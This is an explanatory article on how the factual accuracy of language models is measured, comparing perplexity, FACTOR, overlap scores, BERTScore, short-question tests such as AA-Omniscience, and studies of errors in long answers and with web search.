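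where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if the model had been choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step.

If a model gives every token in a 200-token text a probability of 0.5, the text's perplexity is 2.00. Suppose one number is replaced with a false one that the model gives a probability of only 0.1, and the other probabilities stay the same. The perplexity rises only to about 2.02, because it averages the log probabilities of all 200 tokens. Ten unusual but harmless words at 0.1 each would instead raise it to 2.17, so a tester who saw only the perplexities would think the text with the unusual words was worse.

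That example also assumes that the model gives the false number a low probability. If the probability were 0.6, as it might be for a popular misconception, the perplexity would fall slightly below 2.00.

Developers normally measure a model's perplexity on existing articles that it has not seen in training. A low perplexity means that the model predicts those articles well, but it doesn't show what the model would write about the same subjects.

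A tester can instead calculate the perplexity of an answer that the model itself wrote, in the hope that models are less sure of what they make up. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests this idea on short factual questions with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It reports AUROC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. When the prompt contained no example answers and GPT-4o mini judged which answers were wrong, perplexity averaged 0.73 for Llama, which makes it a weak warning sign, and 0.57 for Mistral, which makes it close to useless.

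### FACTOR: one true sentence against three false ones

The difference between 2.00 and 2.02 is small, but it does contain information. If two texts are identical except for one number, the number must account for the whole difference in perplexity. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, built a test on this principle and called it FACTOR. Software creates each item in four steps:

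1. It picks a sentence of at least ten words from a document, such as a Wikipedia article. Everything before that sentence becomes the passage that the model reads.
2. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, writes false versions of the sentence. It first plans a small edit and then writes out the changed sentence.
3. Another model checks that each version contradicts the original. The software also discards versions that GPT-2 finds much less probable than the original, since these are likely to be clumsy.
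4. The software keeps three false versions, with different kinds of error where possible.

One passage is about a judge named Donne, and its true continuation reads "After completing his term, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985." Possible false versions change the year to 1987, replace "After" with "Before", or have him decline the position. The model gets a point if it assigns the true continuation the lowest perplexity of the four options. This is the same as length-corrected scoring in multiple-choice tests. Guessing would score 25%.

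The largest version has 2,994 items from Wikipedia. Muhlgay and colleagues checked 414 of its false sentences by hand and found that 97.6% were false, 94.0% were fluent and 87.4% were self-consistent. Self-consistency matters because a model can reject a sentence that contradicts itself, such as one in which a couple divorce before they marry, without knowing anything about the couple. They also made a version from news articles and one from experts' questions and answers. The best scores among models of up to 66 billion parameters were 58% on Wikipedia, 68% on news and 56% on the expert questions and answers.

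FACTOR and perplexity usually ranked the models in the same order. One exception was on Wikipedia text, where GPT-J-6B had a slightly better perplexity than OPT-66B (7.4 versus 7.6, where lower is better) but a lower FACTOR score (53.5% versus 57.7%). With almost 3,000 items, a gap of four points is too large to be chance. The two measures also disagreed on a pair of models with 2.7 billion parameters, but their FACTOR scores differed by only 0.3 points, which could easily be noise.

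Muhlgay and colleagues had GPT-J and OPT-66B continue the passages to find out which ranking better predicted what the models would write. Each model got the passage and the start of the true sentence, up to the word where a false version differed. In the judge example, the model continued from "After completing his term, he". For each model, they took 100 cases in which it had rated the true sentence more likely than the false one and 100 in which it had not, and generated three continuations per case, 1,200 in all. People then marked whether each continuation stated the fact correctly, contradicted it or didn't mention it.

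More than half of the continuations didn't mention the fact. Among those that did, the shares that were correct were:

| Model | Where it had preferred the true sentence | Where it had preferred the false one | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 30.0% | 10.5% | 24.8% |
| OPT-66B | 46.6% | 4.6% | 38.8% |

OPT-66B wrote more accurate text than the other model, as the FACTOR scores had predicted and perplexity had not. This is evidence that FACTOR predicts accuracy better than perplexity does, but it comes from only one pair of models.

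In the first column of figures, GPT-J wrote something false in 70% of the cases where it had preferred the true sentence and then mentioned the fact at all. The weights used in the averages imply that it preferred the true sentence in about 73% of pairs, and OPT-66B in about 81%. Correcting for blind guessing between two sentences, as with a multiple-choice score, gives 47% and 63%, still far above the 25% and 39% that the models achieved in writing. A model can assign a higher probability to the correct year, 1985, than to 1987 and still spread most of its probability over other wrong years, any of which can come up when it writes. Both models are several years old, but the six chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested in 2026 also did worse when they had to produce an answer than when they could choose one.

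Muhlgay and colleagues present FACTOR as a complement to checking what models write, and there is a good argument for using both. Checking only a model's own statements covers just the facts that appear in its output, which tend to be common ones. FACTOR lets the tester choose the facts, including rare ones. But each item tests only one sentence after a correct passage, and the tester needs the model's token probabilities, which the companies behind many commercial chatbots don't provide.

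### ROUGE and BLEU

Overlap scores do apply to text that the model has written. The reference text is usually by a person. Researchers designed BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts single words:

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2m}{r + c}$$

where m is the number of matching words, r the length of the reference and c the length of the answer. This is the common F1 version, which combines recall (m/r) and precision (m/c). A repeated word counts only as often as it appears in both texts. ROUGE-L uses the same formula, but m is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

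BLEU also looks at sequences of two, three and four words:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

where p_n is the share of the answer's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The first factor lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference is "Maternal IgG protects the baby for about six months", and a model writes "Maternal IgG protects the baby for about five years". The sentences share seven of their nine words, so ROUGE-1 is 7/9, or 0.78. For BLEU, the fractions that match are 7/9 for single words, 6/8 for pairs, 5/7 for triples and 4/6 for sequences of four. Their product is 0.278, and the BLEU score is its fourth root, 0.73.

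Another model's output is "Antibodies from the mother shield the newborn for roughly half a year". This agrees with the reference but shares only "for" and one "the" with it. ROUGE-1 is 4/21, and BLEU is zero because the two sentences share no pair of neighbouring words.

| Answer | Agrees with the reference | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "... protects the baby for about five years" | No | 0.78 | 0.73 |
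| "... shield the newborn for roughly half a year" | Yes | 0.19 | 0 |

Testers usually calculate BLEU over a whole set of texts, and some software adjusts the zeros for single sentences, but neither practice would reverse the order here. Adding a negation also barely lowers the ROUGE-1 score. "Maternal IgG never protects the baby for about six months" scores 0.95.

A false word lowers the score even less in a longer text. The eight-claim paragraph about IgG has 70 words, and correcting its two false claims requires changing only three words. Its ROUGE-1 against the corrected version would be 0.96, although a quarter of its claims are false.

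### What people thought of high-scoring answers

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, showed how badly ROUGE can fail on real answers. They built a system for ELI5, a collection of questions and paragraph-length answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The system had the best scores on the public leaderboard, and they then tried to work out what those scores meant. ROUGE-L here runs from 0 to 100, and each generated answer was scored against the human answer it matched best.

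| Text submitted as the answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier system with document search | 16.1 |
| A human answer to a random other question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another earlier system | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer to the question | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

Repeating the question, which answers nothing, scored higher than both earlier systems. On a separate set of hidden test questions, it still scored higher than RAG and close to BART + DPR. The new system scored higher than the human answers, but when volunteers compared 203 pairs of answers without knowing which was which, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. The rest were ties.

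Krishna and colleagues suspect the score fails because such questions allow so many good answers. Two people explaining what causes traffic may mention different causes and share few words besides common ones. Length also raises the score. Shortening their system's answers, which averaged 187 words, lowered the ROUGE-L score.

The study measures preference rather than truth. Many of the volunteers were computer science students judging answers on history or biology, and they said they often couldn't tell whether an answer was correct. They mostly complained that one of the answers wandered off topic. The result therefore shows that ROUGE-L is a poor measure of a long answer's quality, and is only indirect evidence that it is a poor measure of truth.

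### Grading facts with ROUGE

*The Illusion of Progress* is about hallucination detectors, programs that try to flag false answers. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false, and many have counted any answer with a ROUGE-L score below 0.3 as a hallucination.

If the reference is one word and an n-word answer contains it, the ROUGE-L score is 2/(n + 1), which falls below the 0.3 threshold once n reaches six. A model that answers "when was *Pride and Prejudice* written?" with a sentence of six or more words ending in the right year, 1813, therefore counts as hallucinating. But the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

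On questions that people had typed into Google, Mistral's measured accuracy was 7.8% with ROUGE and 39.0% with the judge model. Adding five examples of short answers to the prompt changed these figures to 20.9% and 35.8%, which suggests that much of the gap was due to the style of the answers. ROUGE gave the lower accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, question set and prompt. It greatly overstated misinformation here, although simple scores are usually criticized for understating it.

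Three people also marked 200 of Mistral's answers. The judge model and ROUGE both flagged about 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. But only 40% of the answers ROUGE flagged were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE's weakness as missing many errors, but the paper's abstract and figures both point to false alarms.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately picked cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The two can't have disagreed on all 200, because then only one of them would have caught each wrong answer, and they couldn't both have caught 96%. Still, the selection probably makes both methods look worse than they would on a random sample.

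Grading with ROUGE also made weak detectors look accurate. Perplexity detected Mistral's wrong answers to the Google questions with an AUROC of 0.85 under ROUGE grading, but only 0.58 under the judge model's grading. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, but that is relative to the lower figure, and the usual calculation gives 31%. Answer length had an even higher AUROC under ROUGE, 0.93, which fell to 0.63 with the judge model. Answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below the ROUGE threshold, whether they were true or not, so a detector could do well by picking out long answers.

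These results are all for short answers, because the prompt told the models to be as brief as possible. Longer answers would make the length problem worse, since the fixed threshold already failed on single sentences.

### Comparing meanings with BERTScore

BERTScore tries to solve the problem of paraphrase. It uses a model such as BERT to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. Words with similar uses get similar vectors. For each word in the reference, the software finds the most similar word in the answer and averages the results:

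$$R = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\;\max_{j}\;\cos(x_i, y_j)$$

where x_i and y_j are the vectors of the words in the reference and the answer, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Doing the same from answer to reference gives a precision, and the two combine into one score, as with ROUGE.

This should raise the score of the sentence about the newborn, since "newborn" is close to "baby" and "shield" to "protects". It does little to lower the score of the false sentence. "Five" and "six" appear in much the same contexts, as do "years" and "months", so their vectors are also similar, and the other seven words are identical.

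*The Illusion of Progress* compares several scores with the judge model's verdicts. The figures below are again AUROC values, averaged over three sets of short questions.

| Score | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples | Llama, with examples | Mistral, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| BERTScore | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| BLEU | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

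BERTScore did worse than ROUGE in every column. Both were checked against a judge model rather than people, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but there is no sign in them that comparing vectors fixes the problem. ROUGE's AUROC figures are surprisingly good. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so ROUGE ranked short answers in roughly the right order, and much of the error came from the cut-off at 0.3.

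In longer answers, vector similarity can match facts that are plainly different. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives the example of "Nobel Prize in Literature" and "Nobel Peace Prize", which a vector search may pair up. Counting shared words can also produce false matches, and it can miss true ones. In the paper's example, a reference list of film directors includes Federico Fellini, but the answer calls him "Il Maestro", so word matching misses him. It also matches "Bergman Jr." in the answer to the Bergman on the list, who is a different person.

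### Where overlap scores are still useful

Overlap scores work best when there are few acceptable ways to write the answer, as with a name, a date or a short phrase in a fixed format. Krishna and colleagues note that translation and summarisation also restrict what a system can write more than open questions do. Even in these cases, a tester should compare a sample of the scores with human verdicts before choosing a threshold.

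Shared words are also good evidence of copying. Krishna and colleagues used them to test whether their system relied on the Wikipedia passages it retrieved. When they replaced those passages with random ones, the answers shared almost as many words with the original passages as before (51.2% compared with 52.3%), so the system had been making little use of its sources. Perplexity had made the system look better, because it improved slightly, from 18.1 to 17.8, when the system had retrieved passages to read.

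Ardestani and colleagues compare a long answer with a list of reference facts. They first use word overlap, which takes little compute, to shortlist the statements most likely to match each fact. They then use vector similarity to add possible matches with different wording. A judge model, rather than either score, determines whether the shortlisted statements actually state the fact.

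## Short open questions, and whether they predict long answers

Short open questions give a model no options to choose from and no sentence to complete. A model that scores well on them can recall single facts, but it may still get the same facts wrong in a paragraph. Several studies from 2025 looked at how errors change as answers get longer.

### Three verdicts instead of two

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, is one of the most widely used tests of this kind. A judge model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which covers abstentions. To discourage guessing, OpenAI suggested giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty for a wrong answer.

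*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses this scoring, with a penalty of 1, for 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, including law, medicine and software. The paper comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The company used software to write the questions from authoritative sources and to remove those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models have no web search and are told to answer only if they are confident.

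One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. The judge model marks "28.0" as incorrect and "I'm not certain" as not attempted. A fourth verdict, partially correct, covers replies such as "25", which are accurate but not precise enough.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, the main score is

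$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, and abstaining scores zero, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored higher than they would have by abstaining on every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

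Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, and the new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

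### What the "hallucination rate" counts

The leaderboard also lists a "hallucination rate" for each model, which is easy to misread as the share of its answers that are false. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it didn't get right. A model with 68.4% accuracy and a 70% hallucination rate doesn't get 31.6% of the questions right and gives wrong answers to 70% of those, or about 22% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.1 nearly matches this example. Its accuracy is 68% and its net score is 46, and the 22-point difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly.

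The table shows the same arithmetic for other models. It includes results that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September for two Claude models on the first version of the test.

| Model | Test version | Correct | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | First | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-5 (high) | First | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | First | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% |
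| Claude Fable 5.1 | First | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | about 59% | 11% | 5% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 answered the same share of questions wrongly, but Fable 5's hallucination rate was more than twice as high. Fable 5 answered far more questions correctly, and the rate's denominator excludes correct answers. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the hallucination rate rose by nine points, but the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by less than two. The share answered correctly rose by about the same amount, so the net score stayed level.

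Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon differ more in behaviour. Fable 5.1 got more questions right, but 22% to 24% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 7% for Carbon, which abstained much more often. Users might prefer Fable 5.1 if they want as many answers as possible, or Carbon if they can't check them.

None of these percentages is an error rate for everyday use. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they used models' results to make sure the set was hard enough. The exam question about IgG would probably have been too easy. Many chatbots can also search the web, which this test doesn't allow.

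### The same facts, alone and in a longer answer

To isolate the effect of length, a tester has to ask for the same facts in short and long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) did this with 600 Wikipedia articles, half on popular topics and half on obscure ones. For each article, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions and one longer request for the same five facts. On maternal antibodies, the short questions might be which class crosses the placenta, what carries it across, when transfer starts, when most of it happens and how long the protection lasts. The longer request would be for an explanation of the subject that covers those five points. The researchers checked all 3,600 questions and requests by hand and found faults in 77.

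The tests covered 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models had to answer each short question in one sentence and give only the requested information in the longer answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each fact with the reference answer. Its verdicts agreed with a person's on 92% of the short answers and about 95% of the facts in the long ones.

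Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right in either format. Every model did better on the short questions except the two smallest, Gemma-3 1B and Llama-3 1B, which did badly in both formats.

For almost every model, the verdicts in the two formats matched on 73% to 78% of the facts, but a model that got 45% right in one format and 40% in the other would match on 51% by chance.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also score each fact +1 if the model got it right in both formats, −1 if it got it wrong in both, and 0 otherwise. A model's average score always equals the sum of its two accuracies minus 1, so it is negative whenever the model's accuracy, averaged across the two formats, is below half. Every model's average was negative, between −0.01 and −0.51. The researchers call this their most critical finding, but the accuracy figures already show it.

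The matching rate is more informative. For the 14 models that did better on short questions, most mismatches were facts that the model got right when asked about them alone but wrong in the longer answer. Since at least 22% of all facts were mismatches, more than 11% of all facts were of this kind. A model that got 50% of the short questions right therefore got more than a fifth of those same facts wrong in its longer answers.

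Some of these failures were omissions. The judge model was told to give a fact zero if the longer answer didn't address it, so the score doesn't separate false statements from missing ones. In that respect, it is closer to factual recall than to factual precision. The score also doesn't cover claims the model added. In the running example, the false claim that IgG is the largest antibody molecule wouldn't have lowered the score, because none of the five questions was about size.

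Accuracy in the longer answers fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once makes it harder for a model to retrieve each fact. But the later questions may have been harder, since o3-mini could have started with the most obvious facts about each topic. The paper reports accuracy by position only for the longer answers. Reporting it for the short questions too, or shuffling the order of the requests, would help separate the two explanations.

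The researchers also looked for the cause inside four small Qwen models. They zeroed the output of one component at a time and measured how much the model's score for each token of the answer fell. A token's "circuit" was the set of its most important components, with enough included to recover 90% of its score. They then compared the circuits for the short and long versions of 240 facts.

The two circuits shared an average of 32% of their components for the 120 facts that a model got right in both formats, and 27% for the 120 it got right in only one. A classifier that used six measures of similarity told the groups apart with 76% accuracy (the abstract gives 78%), compared with 50% for guessing. This may mean that a model sometimes retrieves the same fact in different ways, one of which fails. However, when only one answer is right, the two answers usually contain different words, which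 could account for the different components without explaining the error.

### Whether early mistakes cause later ones

One explanation for errors in long answers is that a model generates false claims to support its earlier mistakes. Zhang, Press and colleagues described this in 2023 and called it snowballing. For example, a model that wrongly labels a number as not prime may then give false factors for it. They found that models could often identify such follow-up claims as false when asked about them separately, so the errors weren't simply due to a lack of knowledge. They tested models from that time, including GPT-4, on questions with short answers.

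Obaid ul Islam and colleagues see further evidence of snowballing in the streaks of right and wrong facts in their longer answers. But streaks would appear even if no answer affected the next, because a model that has just got four facts right is probably writing about a topic it knows well. Suppose that a model gets 60% of facts right on half of the topics and 20% on the other half, and that each answer is independent of the others. This invented example produces almost the same figures:

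| Earlier facts in the answer | Reported accuracy on the next fact | Accuracy in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous one wrong | 30% | 33% |
| Previous one right | 45% | 50% |
| Previous three wrong | 24% | 24% |
| Previous four right | 57% | 60% |

The study mixed popular and obscure topics, so its topics probably differ widely in difficulty. The streaks are therefore weak evidence that one error causes another.

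A better test is to plant an error and see how it affects the text that follows. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies, then altered facts in the opening sentence. In one example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The model then continued from both the original and the altered sentence, and the researchers measured factual precision in each part.

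| Part of the biography | Original opening | Altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The planted errors had almost no effect on the rest of the text. Zhao and colleagues also looked at the order of errors in ordinary biographies. An unsupported claim made the next one slightly more likely to be unsupported too (a correlation of about 0.1), but they found no clear link between claims further apart. Their calculation subtracts each answer's average error rate, which largely removes the effect of hard topics. This probably explains why they found much weaker streaks than Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did.

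However, snowballing is more likely when the rest of an answer has to justify its opening, as in the prime number example. A chatbot that begins by telling a parent that a baby needs no vaccines for five years would then have to explain why. The planted-error test doesn't cover this kind of answer. It shows that mistakes needn't spread through loosely connected facts, such as those in a biography, where the rest of the text doesn't have to justify a date of birth.

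### Length or obscurity

Longer answers also tend to include more obscure details. A model can fill 100 words about a judge with the main dates and positions, but at 500 words it has to add less familiar facts or padding. If the less familiar facts are more often wrong, the error rate will rise with length even though length isn't the direct cause.

Zhao and colleagues first measured the overall effect of length by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths from 100 to 500 words. Software checked each claim against Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google results. The last column below shows the estimated error rate in the added text if the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words.

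| Requested length | Supported claims | Estimated error rate in the added words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 94.5% | 5.5% (whole answer) |
| 200 words | 92.2% | about 10% |
| 500 words | 90.5% | about 11% |

On this estimate, the error rate roughly doubles after the first 100 words and then stays almost level. The estimate is rough because a longer biography isn't simply the shorter one with sentences added, but it fits the planted-error experiment, in which the original openings were markedly more accurate than the sentences after them. GPT-4o also wrote about 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, and its precision on these fell only from 98.1% to 96.9% as length rose from 100 to 500 words.

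As answers get longer, the number of errors rises much faster than the error rate. A 500-word biography would contain eight to nine times as many unsupported claims as a 100-word one, mostly because it has five times as many claims.

Zhao and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of length from that of obscurity. In one experiment, the model wrote about a person's early or personal life, then wrote 200 words about their career. Making the first part longer, up to about 450 words, changed the precision of the career part by no more than 0.3 points. Writing a longer text first therefore didn't make the model less accurate on a new topic.

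In another experiment, the model wrote answers of about 400 words, either all on one part of a person's life or split between two. Across the same pairs of topics, splitting the answer raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points, for example from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career. Since the total length was the same, the difference must come from how much the model had to write on each topic. Zhao and colleagues call this "facts exhaustion": the model runs out of facts it can reliably recall.

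This is the clearest evidence that obscurity matters more than length itself, but it comes from one 2024 model. Topic mattered more than obscurity or length. Precision was 82.5% in 400-word answers about early life or personal life, compared with 90.5% in 500-word general biographies.

One of the paper's examples doesn't fit the explanation well. The 100-word biography of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge, gives February 2010 as the date he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court. The 200-word version gives 2009, which Zhao and colleagues mark as an error. The model changed a date it had already included in the shorter text, so the error didn't come from adding a more obscure fact. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues measured this kind of inconsistency.

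Errors in obscure claims are also hard to measure. A true detail about someone's childhood may not appear on Wikipedia or in a few search results, so the checker will count it as unsupported. Some of the apparent decline in accuracy may therefore be due to having less evidence available.

*Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found that later sentences were also less accurate and contained more unsupported claims in several other models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. The pattern therefore isn't peculiar to GPT-4o, but sentence position alone can't show whether length or obscurity causes the decline, because writers usually put the best-known facts first. The pattern may not be universal, since Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which longer descriptions did not contain more hallucinations.

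### What a good short-question score supports

A low score on short questions is a useful warning that a model may also get the tested facts wrong in long answers. In the study by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, a model that got half of the short questions wrong would also have missed roughly three quarters or more of those facts in its longer answers. A high score is weaker evidence that long answers will be correct, because the same models often failed to repeat a correct short answer when the request covered five facts. The study tested small open models, and larger ones may repeat more of their correct answers.

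A tester also can't convert a short-question score into an error rate for paragraphs, because the questions may be much harder than anything the model would write about on its own. In November 2025, the most accurate models got only 39% of the AA-Omniscience questions right, while more than 90% of the claims in GPT-4o's general biographies had support. A hard short test can therefore greatly overstate the share of false claims in an ordinary answer. But a single mark per question also doesn't show how many errors a long answer contains. Even at a 5% error rate, a biography with 60 claims has about three false ones.

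There is little evidence on whether the two formats rank models alike. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that larger models did somewhat better on both, which suggests that short questions can separate models with very different abilities. But none of these studies correlates the two rankings, so a small lead on short questions is weak evidence that a model will give more accurate long answers.

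If short questions predict errors in long answers, the share of attempted answers that are wrong may predict them better than accuracy does, because a model can silently leave a detail it is unsure of out of a paragraph, much as it can abstain on a short question. On that reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon should write more reliable paragraphs than Claude Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 gets more short questions right. But AA-Omniscience tells models to abstain when they aren't confident, and a model that follows this instruction may still include doubtful details when a user asks for an explanation without giving that instruction.

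## Choosing the questions and collecting the answers

Short questions don't give an error rate for paragraphs, so testers have to collect long answers and check them. The rate they find depends heavily on the questions they ask. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for the model, gives error rates between 1% and 4% for GPT-5-thinking (the version that reasons before it answers) without web search. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, gave the same model harder questions, also without search, and found an error rate of 65%.

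### Subject and obscurity

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Fan and colleagues told the models to cite sources for their factual claims. A claim counted as hallucinated if its source didn't exist as described or didn't fully support it. For programming, they counted the share of answers that used a software package, function or argument that doesn't exist. They tested two models both with and without web search:

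| Model | Search | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Off | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | On | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Without search, both models failed about twice as often on research papers and medical guidelines as on law. A third of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims would fail in a test that used only legal questions, compared with three quarters in a test that used only questions about medical guidelines. With search on, Opus 4.5 did about equally well in all four subjects, so the order of difficulty also depends on the other settings.

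Within a subject, questions about obscure facts raise the rate of false statements. GPT-5 without reasoning invented code in 29% of its answers about Python, but in 62% to 63% of those about Elixir and Scala, which are much less common programming languages.

Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to compare obscure facts with made-up ones. They asked, for example, for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and which gallery represents a work that doesn't exist. The models tended to abstain on invented works and papers but to give wrong answers about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that a few traces of the real item in the training text are enough to encourage a guess. If so, a test built on made-up items will show a lower error rate than one built on obscure real ones.

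### Where the questions come from

Having a model write the questions is cheap. A language model wrote the 2,280 prompts of LongFact, which ask for detailed answers on 38 topics. Some are about broad concepts, and others about specific objects, such as people or places. The prompts from FActScore, the test by Min and colleagues, ask for biographies of notable people. OpenAI used both sets for GPT-5. Its o3 model listed the claims in each answer and checked them online. Two charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, give the share of claims that were wrong:

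| Model | Search | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | On | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5-thinking | Off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o3 | On | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| o3 | Off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o | Off | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

OpenAI reported that GPT-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. That is true in every column, but o3 was an unusually inaccurate baseline. The older GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, did slightly better than GPT-5-thinking on LongFact and worse on biographies. The LongFact differences are only a few tenths of a point and may be chance. Differences this small also make it hard to tell good models apart using LongFact.

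A company that runs a chatbot can take questions from its users instead. OpenAI tested GPT-5-thinking, with search on, on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.5% of the claims were wrong, four to six times the rate on the public prompts. The grading may explain some of the difference, because on user traffic OpenAI explicitly counted minor errors as well as major ones. Real questions are the best guide to how often users encounter false statements, but nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

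Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, published in December 2025, combines four tests: factual questions that models answer from memory, questions that need web search, questions about images, and long answers based on a supplied document. Its overall score therefore does not measure the rate of false statements in long answers. The document test measures whether an answer is faithful to its source, which is different from whether the answer is true.

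### Follow-up questions

Most tests stop after one answer, but people often continue the conversation. In HalluHard, a second language model reads the conversation and writes the next question. It does this twice, so each conversation contains three answers from the model being tested. Later answers tended to have higher error rates in law, research and medicine, and lower error rates in programming.

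Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and point out that wrong citations from the first answer sometimes reappear. On the research questions, the share that reappeared ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2, so repeated citations can explain only part of the rise.

The follow-up questions may also be harder. For legal conversations, the question-writing model had instructions to be "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles", and narrow questions require more obscure facts. Narrowing seems to have had the opposite effect in programming conversations, which began with a broad request to build something and moved on to fixing a single function, where there was less to make up. A tester could separate the two explanations by also asking each follow-up question in a new conversation, reworded to make sense on its own.

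### Web search

Search lowered the average HalluHard rate by 16 points for GPT-5.2-thinking and by 30 for Opus 4.5. But with search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming. In OpenAI's tests, search helped most on biographies, where the models made the most mistakes from memory. For o3, it removed more than three quarters of the errors in biographies but only about a quarter of the errors in answers about concepts.

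On HalluHard's research questions, search removed most of the invented sources but fewer of the unsupported details:

| Model | Search | Source wrong or missing | Content not supported by source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Off | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | On | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0% | 29.5% |

One model cited the correct paper for SimpleQA, a test made up of short questions, but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". In fact, SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time. A user who only checked that the paper exists would have missed the error.

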